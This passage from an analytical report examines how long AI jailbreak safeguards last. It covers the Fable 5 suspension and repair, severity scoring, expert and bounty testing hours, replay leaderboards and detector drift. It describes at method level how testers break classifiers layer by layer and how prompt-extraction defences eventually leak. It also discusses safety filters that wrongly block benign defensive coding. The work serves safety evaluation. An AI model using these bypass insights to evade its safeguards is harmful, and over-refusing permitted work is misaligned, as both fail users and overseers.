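Nobody in a position to judge the finding was neutral. Anthropic was losing sales every day the model stayed off. It had also chosen Moussouris, although she said it was not paying her (in a report quoted by Willison, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other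 companies' models and rate the risk. That would be more predictable than what happened in June, but the government would still be assessing evidence for its own decisions.

### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

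The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the repair as a single filter tuned to block one technique. The 99% figure comes from a static test on one known attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how much more often. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic did block the behaviour, so she was wrong if she meant that no filter could, but the extra flags do weaken the model for defence, as she had predicted.

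That trade-off follows from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or breaking into a network, are also part of a professional tester's job. Finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find belongs here.
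- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and repairing simple or already identified flaws.

Anthropic wants its classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests. If the boundary were set exactly where high risk begins, every small error would let something dangerous through. Anthropic therefore also blocks a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, and some benign requests are blocked by mistake. A jailbreak that only just gets past the classifiers obtains help with a low-risk request within this margin rather than an exploit or ransomware.

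Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and it says Amazon's finding falls within that margin. A larger margin makes early reports of successful jailbreaks almost certain, because the model refuses many nearly harmless requests that someone can then "unlock". The time to the first bypass is therefore a poor measure of how well the model's most dangerous capabilities are protected.

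The repair is in some tension with Anthropic's own categories, under which fixing known flaws is benign. Some of the code in Amazon's test had publicly catalogued flaws, so in trying to stop the technique, Anthropic was probably blocking some requests it would have preferred to allow.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners. They include Amazon, whose report led to the suspension, so Amazon is helping to write the standard for judging such reports. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

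The level depends on four scores, which assessors add together. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise.

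The table applies these rules to Amazon's finding and to a universal jailbreak in two situations. Anthropic has not published a rating for any of these three cases, so the entries are inferences from its draft.

| Axis | Amazon's technique | Universal jailbreak, posted publicly | Same jailbreak, kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if weaker models can do the same | 4, if it unlocks expert-level attacks | 4 |
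| Breadth | Not scored | Top score | Top score |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, if it works on the first or second try | The same |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Top score | 0, if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 | Lower total, though assessors may raise the level |

The CJS-4 entry matches one of Anthropic's worked examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives the top rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic gives CJS-0 to an example of a common database attack taken from ordinary tutorials.

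Amazon's technique rates CJS-0 only if one accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. A government assessor who thought the technique might reveal harder flaws in unfamiliar code would credit it with some capability gain and then have to score the other three axes. The assessor could also raise the final level if no quick repair was possible. Moussouris believed this behaviour had no quick repair, though for very different reasons. In June, the scale would have clarified where the two sides disagreed, but it probably would not have brought them to agree.

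A rating also needs a date, because publication raises discoverability overnight and, as in the Log4Shell example, capability gain falls as rival tools improve.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry has used for nearly two decades to rate flaws. That system gave organisations a common way to discuss flaws, but they relied on it too heavily to decide what to repair first, even though its basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber expects similar trouble with the draft, because the same jailbreak matters far more on a model that controls live infrastructure than on a customer-service chatbot. It also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates.

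CNAS proposes its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the obtained material is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the method). Depth, the main addition, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a conversation or a long agent task. AISI's testing before launch shows why this distinction is useful. Its testers got answers to single questions within hours but days later still could not reliably complete long attacks.

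### From July to December

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could privately submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also began to set up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. There is no known public count of the submissions or of how many were serious. Moussouris was not reassured by the new safeguards and in July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". (Anthropic later relaxed the biology classifier, too.)

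Also in July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but withheld the method. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic, AISI nor any other competent tester is known to have confirmed the claim. Withholding the method would be responsible if it worked, but it also prevents anyone from checking. Pliny usually publishes his results, so he may have withheld this one because he thought it more dangerous or because it would not have stood up to scrutiny. His record makes the claim worth taking seriously, but Anthropic disputed several points of his previous claim about the same model, which is a reason not to accept this one without a demonstration.

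Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for the model. In June, Anthropic had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The two claims are not equivalent, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to use and known only to a few trusted testers might fall below critical on the draft scale.

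Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic therefore openly allowed most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 less than three months earlier, in June, and did so on a model with stronger cyber skills. The June results had led the government to restrict Fable 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit writing. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the new model, but says its safeguards block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch.

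### How long did it hold?

The answer ranges from about a day to at least three weeks, depending on which event stops the clock.

| Event | Time after release on June 9 | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| First public claim of a jailbreak | 1 to 2 days | Pliny made the claim, but Anthropic denies that it was a jailbreak |
| First bypass that Anthropic acknowledged | 3 days at most | Both sides accept the result but disagree about its severity |
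| A working method becomes widely known | About 6 days | The model was offline by then |
| First confirmed universal jailbreak in cybersecurity | None known; at least 21 days | Anthropic's last clear statement is from June 30 |

The six days need some explanation. By June 15 the press had described Amazon's technique in enough detail for others to copy it. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) had also seen underground discussions of alleged jailbreaks for the new models by June 16, without establishing that any of them worked. But Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 on June 12 and had a classifier against Amazon's technique in place before the model came back. The public never had both the description and an unrepaired model to use it on. (Some methods may have been available even earlier, since Hall counted 11 jailbreaks that already worked before one made headlines.)

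For a universal jailbreak, the 21 days could be extended to 179 by counting up to December 5 and taking the lack of a confirmed report to mean that the safeguards held. The public had access for at most about 160 of those days. If Pliny's July claim is true, the safeguards lasted between 22 and 52 days. Anthropic's forecast was several days of continuous attack by top experts. It cannot be checked against any of these figures because nobody has published how many hours skilled attackers spent on the model after its release.

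## How much expert effort it takes to break a model

Professional testers can record how long they take to break a model, but nobody records the hours that strangers spend attacking it after release. In AISI's published times, its experts took between ten minutes and about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. Public contests have run for thousands of hours and produced one universal jailbreak or none. Developers cite both kinds of figures as evidence about their safeguards, but readers can't compare them without knowing who was attacking, what the attackers could see and what counted as success.

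### From ten minutes to seven hours

As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its main evidence of progress is a comparison of two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer searched for a single attack on each model that would make it comply with most requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the first model took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

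AISI describes the rise from ten minutes to seven hours as a 40-fold increase in expert effort, but the two times measure different kinds of work. Experts took ten minutes to find and apply someone else's attack to the first model, and seven hours to create a new one for the second. The gap mainly shows that the known attack AISI used on the first model, and presumably others like it, no longer worked on the second. That is a real gain, because it stops everyone who can only copy existing attacks. It doesn't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder, since nobody timed an expert inventing one for the first model.

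AISI doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them. If they came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect how hard each developer tried rather than six months of progress.

Luck also affects this comparison, because there is only one time for each model. Under the constant hazard rate introduced earlier, two equally strong models would produce a gap of 40-fold or more in this direction about once in 41 comparisons. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate a trend, so the gap may be larger than it would be for most pairs.

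The test measured whether the model complied. AISI notes that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### Providers, categories and access

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) gave approximate times for the same kind of attack on different targets. The table combines these times with the comparison above.

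| What differs | Easier target | Harder target | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| Developer, among recent models (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse | 30 |
| Access | Open-weight model | Well-defended hosted model | 15 |

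The difference between request types comes from where developers focus their effort. A classifier trained to catch biological misuse does not block fraud or hate speech. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because a strict filter would disrupt fewer harmless requests. Even within one category, AISI found gaps, including some malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

According to Davies, a model can look robust in its system card and still be shown producing toxic text on Twitter soon after launch, because the card describes a category that takes experts five hours to break, while the toxic text comes from one that takes them ten minutes.

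Safeguards differ between developers in ways that matter to customers but that customers can't see. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks broke some very recent models, while specialists needed many hours to break others. It attributes this mostly to how much each company invests in its defences, and much less to how capable the model is. A recent release date is therefore weak evidence that a model is well protected.

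Open-weight models resist attacks poorly because attackers can remove the protections. Some hosted models have a milder form of this problem. They are easier to attack when the developer lets customers train them further on their own data or offers an interface without some of the usual safeguards.

The time it takes to jailbreak a frontier model can vary by a factor of 10 to 30 depending on the developer or the type of request, almost as much as the change AISI measured over six months. The claim that models now take hours to break is true of the best-defended category of request on the best-defended systems.

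### The cyber results of 2026

In 2026, published measurements of expert effort shifted from biology to cybersecurity, where harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for that model. The jailbreak produced forbidden output for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long exchanges where the model used tools.

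The six-hour figure comes from before OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards. A configuration problem in the version it gave AISI kept the testers from checking the final set-up, so the released model may have taken much more effort to break, or about the same. OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, and says the launch version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. That result covers only known attacks, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a new one.

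AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of repeated attack and repair, often within hours. According to OpenAI, some of these jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

AISI's repeated success after each round of repairs is stronger evidence than a single measurement of how long it took to break the model. If a system had only a few weaknesses, each repair would leave fewer to find, and the search should soon slow down or fail. But OpenAI published neither the number of rounds nor the hours spent on each. If later rounds took longer, the repairs were making new weaknesses harder to find, whereas rounds of equal length would mean they were only closing individual holes.

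*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported a different result for the same model in late July. GPT-5.6 Sol was not broken in FAR.AI's tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. The two findings on GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible because, before FAR.AI published, OpenAI had worked on the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, and a model that withstands one test may still be broken by testers with more time, skill or inside information.

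For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of its skill the model kept. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. The card gives neither the hours the four organisations spent nor a time from AISI, so its result can't be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

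The card does give a figure for computing time, but it is even harder to interpret. One measured part of the automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says the newer figure is a partial count and that its automated attackers had become more efficient, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra less, or that the model was easier or harder to break.

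### Why an outsider's hours would differ

AISI's testers see much more than a customer does. While attacking GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policy and the labels that the classifiers assigned. In its work with AISI on biological misuse, OpenAI also supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model without some of its guardrails. It switched off selected protections and enforcement so that testers could probe parts of the system separately.

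Being able to test a model's layers of protection one at a time can save a lot of effort. Suppose a model has three independent layers, and each lets through one attack in 20. An outsider who sees only that a request failed has to find an attack that passes all three at once, which takes about 8,000 tries. A tester who can work on each layer separately needs about 20 tries per layer, or 60 in total, provided that the three solutions can be combined. Real layers aren't independent and real attackers don't guess at random, so the true advantage is probably smaller, but an outsider could still easily need days or weeks to do what takes the tester hours.

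Outside attackers who repeatedly trigger the monitoring system may also have their accounts banned and need to start over with a new identity, while AISI can ask for enforcement to be turned off.

The time needed to break a model also depends on the testers' expertise. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on its second model. The published hours are for people who have already broken many similar systems, and they exclude the testers' practice on earlier models. By late 2025, AISI's team had been attacking frontier models for about two years. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, that practice is part of the effort, but nobody has counted it.

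Other differences favour outsiders. They have no launch deadline, and thousands of them can try at once. Many don't need a universal jailbreak, because a criminal may want help with only one task. They can also wait for someone else to publish a method. AISI's 10-minute result shows how long an expert needs once a working method is public, and a novice who finds clear instructions may not need much longer.

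No published factor converts a tester's hours into an outsider's. Researchers could estimate one by splitting a team of equally skilled testers, giving half of them ordinary customer access and comparing the times. Until somebody does that, expert hours are most useful for comparing models that the same team attacked with the same access. Even that comparison may fail, as AISI warned about its own shortened work on Fable 5. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

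### Bounties and public challenges

Bounties, in which a company offers money for a jailbreak, come closer to the conditions real attackers face because participants usually work through something like the ordinary product. The best-documented bounties tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

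In 2024 Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one technique. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic built a version that refused far less.

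Anthropic opened that version to the public in February 2025 as a challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. After five days and about 3,700 hours of combined effort, four participants had passed all eight levels. One of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

Later bounties raised the reward. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version. That summer OpenAI offered the same amount for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which sensibly keeps working jailbreaks from spreading but means outsiders may never learn whether anyone won. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a cheaper generation of its classifiers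 had turned up one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That spring, participants in Fable 5's bounty found no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours.

These results look far better than AISI's, but success in a bounty is harder to achieve and more likely to go unreported. A participant who gets detailed answers to nine questions out of ten hasn't won, though an attacker might find that technique very useful. Some participants may also keep a jailbreak to themselves. Companies usually estimate the hours from activity on the site, and they count an hour of casual tinkering the same as an hour of a specialist's work.

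AISI has also tested Constitutional Classifiers. Davies says his team found and reported several attacks and helped Anthropic fix them. He doesn't say which version they attacked or how long it took. His account does show that skilled testers working with the developer found attacks on this kind of defence, even though a large bounty had ended without a winner.

### What a test with no finds proves

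A long test that finds nothing is evidence of strength, and simple statistics show how much. Under the constant hazard rate λ used earlier, the probability of finding no universal jailbreak in T hours of testing is exp(−λT). A high rate would make an empty result unlikely. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which an empty result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = −ln(0.05), which is very close to 3, so

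highest compatible rate ≈ 3 / T.

If testers spend 1,000 hours on a model and find no jailbreaks, the developer still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that similar work would find one about every 333 hours on average. This limit comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of hours tested. It isn't the most likely rate, and the true rate may be far lower.

If testers find one jailbreak, the 3 becomes about 4.7 by the same reasoning. The table shows these limits for the four tests with published hours.

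| Test | Approximate hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest compatible rate per 1,000 hours | Lowest compatible average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers prototype, 2024 | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 | 780 hours |
| Newer classifiers, reported January 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | 1.8 | 570 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 330 hours |

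The February 2025 demonstration is the only one of the four tests in which anybody found a universal jailbreak, but it supports a stronger claim than the two later tests because participants spent many more hours on it. Nobody found one in 3,000 hours of testing the prototype, but this would happen about 44% of the time if the true rate in both the prototype test and the demonstration were one per 3,700 hours. The two results therefore give no good reason to think that the prototype was stronger, although its higher refusal rate makes that plausible.

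By the same rule, a developer needs 3,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak to show at 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. If testers find one along the way, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. Few pre-release schedules allow for that much skilled work. Readers can't apply the rule to the results of the four organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI didn't publish how many hours they spent.

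A single success gives only a rough estimate of how long it takes to break a model. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but if the chance of success stayed constant over time, the average for equally skilled testers could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. AISI may have been lucky or unlucky with GPT-5.5, but luck is a much weaker explanation for its results on GPT-5.6, whose safeguards it broke repeatedly.

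### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that future attackers resemble the testers. Suppose that 950 of a bounty's 1,000 hours came from people with no realistic chance of success, and 50 from specialists. The upper limit on the specialists' success rate is then 3 per 50 hours, so a jailbreak might take them only about 17 hours on average. The bounty result would still be a fair guide to how the model fares against the general public, but not against the few people who do most of the damage by publishing what they find. This difference in skill, together with AISI's privileged access and the different standards of success, probably explains much of the gap between the hours reported by AISI and the thousands of hours reported by the bounties.

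The rule also assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but attackers learn as they go. If a jailbreak takes one person 20 hours of work, a thousand people who each try for an hour won't find it, while a single attacker may find it within a week. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies that tested Fable 5, needed five days just to adapt a jailbreak it already had. A bounty's total hours are therefore more informative if the organiser also publishes how they were divided among participants, especially how many people worked 20 hours or more.

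The hours are also not independent. Participants read the same forums and tend to start with the same published techniques, so the hundredth person to try a familiar method adds almost nothing. A thousand hours of repeated ideas may be worth only a hundred hours of different ones, in which case the limit would be 30 per 1,000 hours rather than 3.

The system must also stay the same throughout the test. Developers often repair a system while testers are attacking it, as OpenAI did during more than a month of private testing on GPT-5.6. The hours testers spent before those repairs were then spent on a weaker system than the one released. If the developer loosens a filter just before launch to reduce false alarms, the testers will have worked on a stronger system than the one released.

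The hazard rate may also rise after the test ends. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects that to continue. A newly published attack method can suddenly raise the rate, even for a model that testers have just spent thousands of hours failing to break.

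## Repeating known attacks on new models and at later dates

The time needed to break a model depends heavily on which expert is trying. Replay tests avoid this problem by reusing existing attacks. Testers can run the same attacks on a series of models to see whether newer releases fix old vulnerabilities. They can also leave one defence unchanged and test it against increasingly recent attacks to see how quickly it becomes less effective. Comparing models is easier and more common, but only testing one defence over time directly measures durability.

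### Old jailbreaks on new Claude models

The bounty company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs it against each new model at release. Hall reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count fell by 30% between the first two models and by 88% between the last two.

The 88% figure is uncertain because Fable 5's suspension cut the test short. Hall calls 11 a minimum and doesn't say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried by then. If 0DIN had tried only an eighth of it, Fable 5 might have been no more resistant than Opus 4.8. But 0DIN had probably tried much more, since the model was online for three days and replaying a stored prompt is quick.

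Outsiders can't check these counts. 0DIN doesn't publish the catalogue, and Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks it contains or what counted as one that "worked". Eleven successes out of 150 would be a much higher rate than 11 out of 10,000. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding vulnerabilities, but that doesn't explain the downward trend, which makes Anthropic look good.

The way a catalogue grows may explain part of the trend. People look for jailbreaks on the models they can use at the time, so 0DIN's catalogue probably held many developed on Opus 4.7 or its predecessors and none developed on Fable 5. Some of these would fail on any new model simply because it responds differently. However, the catalogue presumably grew between releases, so later models faced more attacks. A fairer test would count only jailbreaks developed on other companies' models.

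A successful replay is easier to interpret. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without any changes. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The jailbreak was public before the new model was released, and DeepSeek had not blocked it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI also used known techniques to compare companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. FAR.AI tested the models in the weeks starting June 29 and July 13, 2026.

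The test had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least three quarters of a domain's requests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties were stricter, since a winning jailbreak had to work on all ten questions.

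| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The average costs are what FAR.AI spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower figure of $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries one candidate at a time and stops at the first that passes a strict reliability test. That attacker would pay $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found nothing on either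 model. All these costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The $14,000 figure is another rule-of-three limit, so it mostly depends on how much FAR.AI searched. Timm and colleagues give the same limit for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did worst overall. Even $14,000 is less than the $25,000 that Anthropic and OpenAI have each offered for one.

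FAR.AI ran the same attacks on some older models, and the newer ones were not always harder to jailbreak. Its expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on them. 0DIN's catalogue did show a difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, perhaps because it also counts narrow jailbreaks.

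The biggest limitation is that every attack was static. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, although it considers them particularly effective against well-defended models. For example, FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 produced no universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts broke an earlier version of the model's safeguards in six hours.

The models also had no tools and answered only a message or two, so the results are weak evidence about long cyberattacks. FAR.AI's automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct.

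FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same techniques. It requires developers to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Other companies already use and have publicly described all the defences this requires, so a model that fails lacks protections that its competitors have. A better attack may still succeed against a model that passes. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

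Timm and colleagues promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out and to revise the standard as attacks improved. No later edition of their report was known by early December 2026, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models.

### One detector and ten months of attacks

Very few studies leave a defence unchanged and follow it over time. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this for a jailbreak detector, a classifier that reads each request before the model answers. The paper's dataset contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023.

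About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from JailbreakChat, Alex Albert's website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes in 188 archived copies of the site to estimate which of 76 jailbreaks people were likely using each day. They drew ten a day and paired them with harmful requests. Most of the data is therefore a reconstruction of what was popular rather than a log of real attacks.

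A jailbreak detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Anyone still relying on the original test by then would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of more than 25.

Regular retraining prevented nearly all of this loss. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector caught when it wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000.

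| Detector | Caught over the whole test period | Caught in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% | Not given |

The detector could label its own training data because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. It still recognised most of each week's attacks, and training on them prepared it for the next week's slightly different ones. In the last month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

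Retraining a detector on its own labels works well only if the first detector is good enough. Piet and colleagues trained the first detector on only a week of data and allowed three false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests. With weekly retraining on its own labels, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks. With retraining every two months, it caught 95.5%, the same as with no retraining. When retrained on correct labels, it caught at least 99.6% on either schedule.

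The retrained detector did much worse on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from their data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that worked. A second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also works with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%, but it missed more jailbreaks than the retrained detector did on the ordinary data.

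These rates probably don't carry over to today's commercial classifiers. The data is from 2023 and covers only reusable single-message jailbreaks written by hand. Nobody was trying to beat this detector, so the rise to 5.5% comes only from changes in which jailbreaks were popular. A deliberate attack would presumably degrade the detector's performance faster. However, a missed jailbreak does harm only if it also works on the model behind the detector, and some of the jailbreaks in the data no longer worked.

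### What a short test misses

A test can also mislead if it stops too soon. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studied defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. This problem differs from jailbreaking but also raises the question of how long a defence holds. An automated attacker sent ten attacks per round and used the responses to improve the next ten.

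After 25 rounds, the attacker had extracted everything from the unprotected model. No defence had fully failed, but most had leaked something. Deep and colleagues then let the attacker continue until it got a near-total leak or reached 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the near-total leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
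| Ranking the instructions above the user's requests | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 rounds, but minor leaks |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined, plus the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

Each of the five defences that failed leaked almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then nearly everything in a single round. A leak score from round 200 would have made the last two look safe. The rule of three is a better guide to what the short test could show, because 25 rounds without a near-total leak can't rule out an average of one every eight or nine rounds.

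Deep and colleagues conclude that application code has to enforce security because models can't protect themselves. In support of this, they recorded no leaks in repeated 500-round runs with an output filter that blocks any answer containing text from the instructions. But they also measured leaks by searching answers for the same text. If the attacker had persuaded the model to disguise a secret, the answer could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak, so the perfect score is partly a result of how they measured leaks. Such a filter would also do little against biological misuse, because dangerous advice has no fixed wording to search for.

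Without the filter, the other defences combined did better than that conclusion implies. Each had failed on its own by round 277, but together they allowed only 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks. Swept AI, the company behind much of this research, sells tools for testing such systems and recommends them in the paper.

### Why a catalogue of attacks ages

Developers read the same forums as attackers, so they can train models to refuse public jailbreaks, and many rerun old attacks before each launch. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, and usually wrote new versions of each technique.

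A model that resists an old catalogue of attacks may have become stronger in general, or it may only have learned to recognise those particular prompts. Rewriting the attacks helps show which is true. If the rewritten attacks work as well as the originals once did, the developer has blocked the original wording without fixing the weakness. 0DIN's counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

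Keeping the attacks secret slows this kind of learning. Gray Swan tests dozens of models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. By contrast, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test, so developers could train on at least four of its five parts. However, outsiders can't check private test items, and testing a hosted model still means sending them to its developer's servers, so they aren't completely secret.

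Testers can add new attacks instead, but then scores from different months are no longer comparable. The security company F5 rates models every month, with higher scores for those that are harder to attack. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025), its library gains more than 10,000 attack prompts a month. Four models stayed in the top ten of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) from May to August 2026:

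| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
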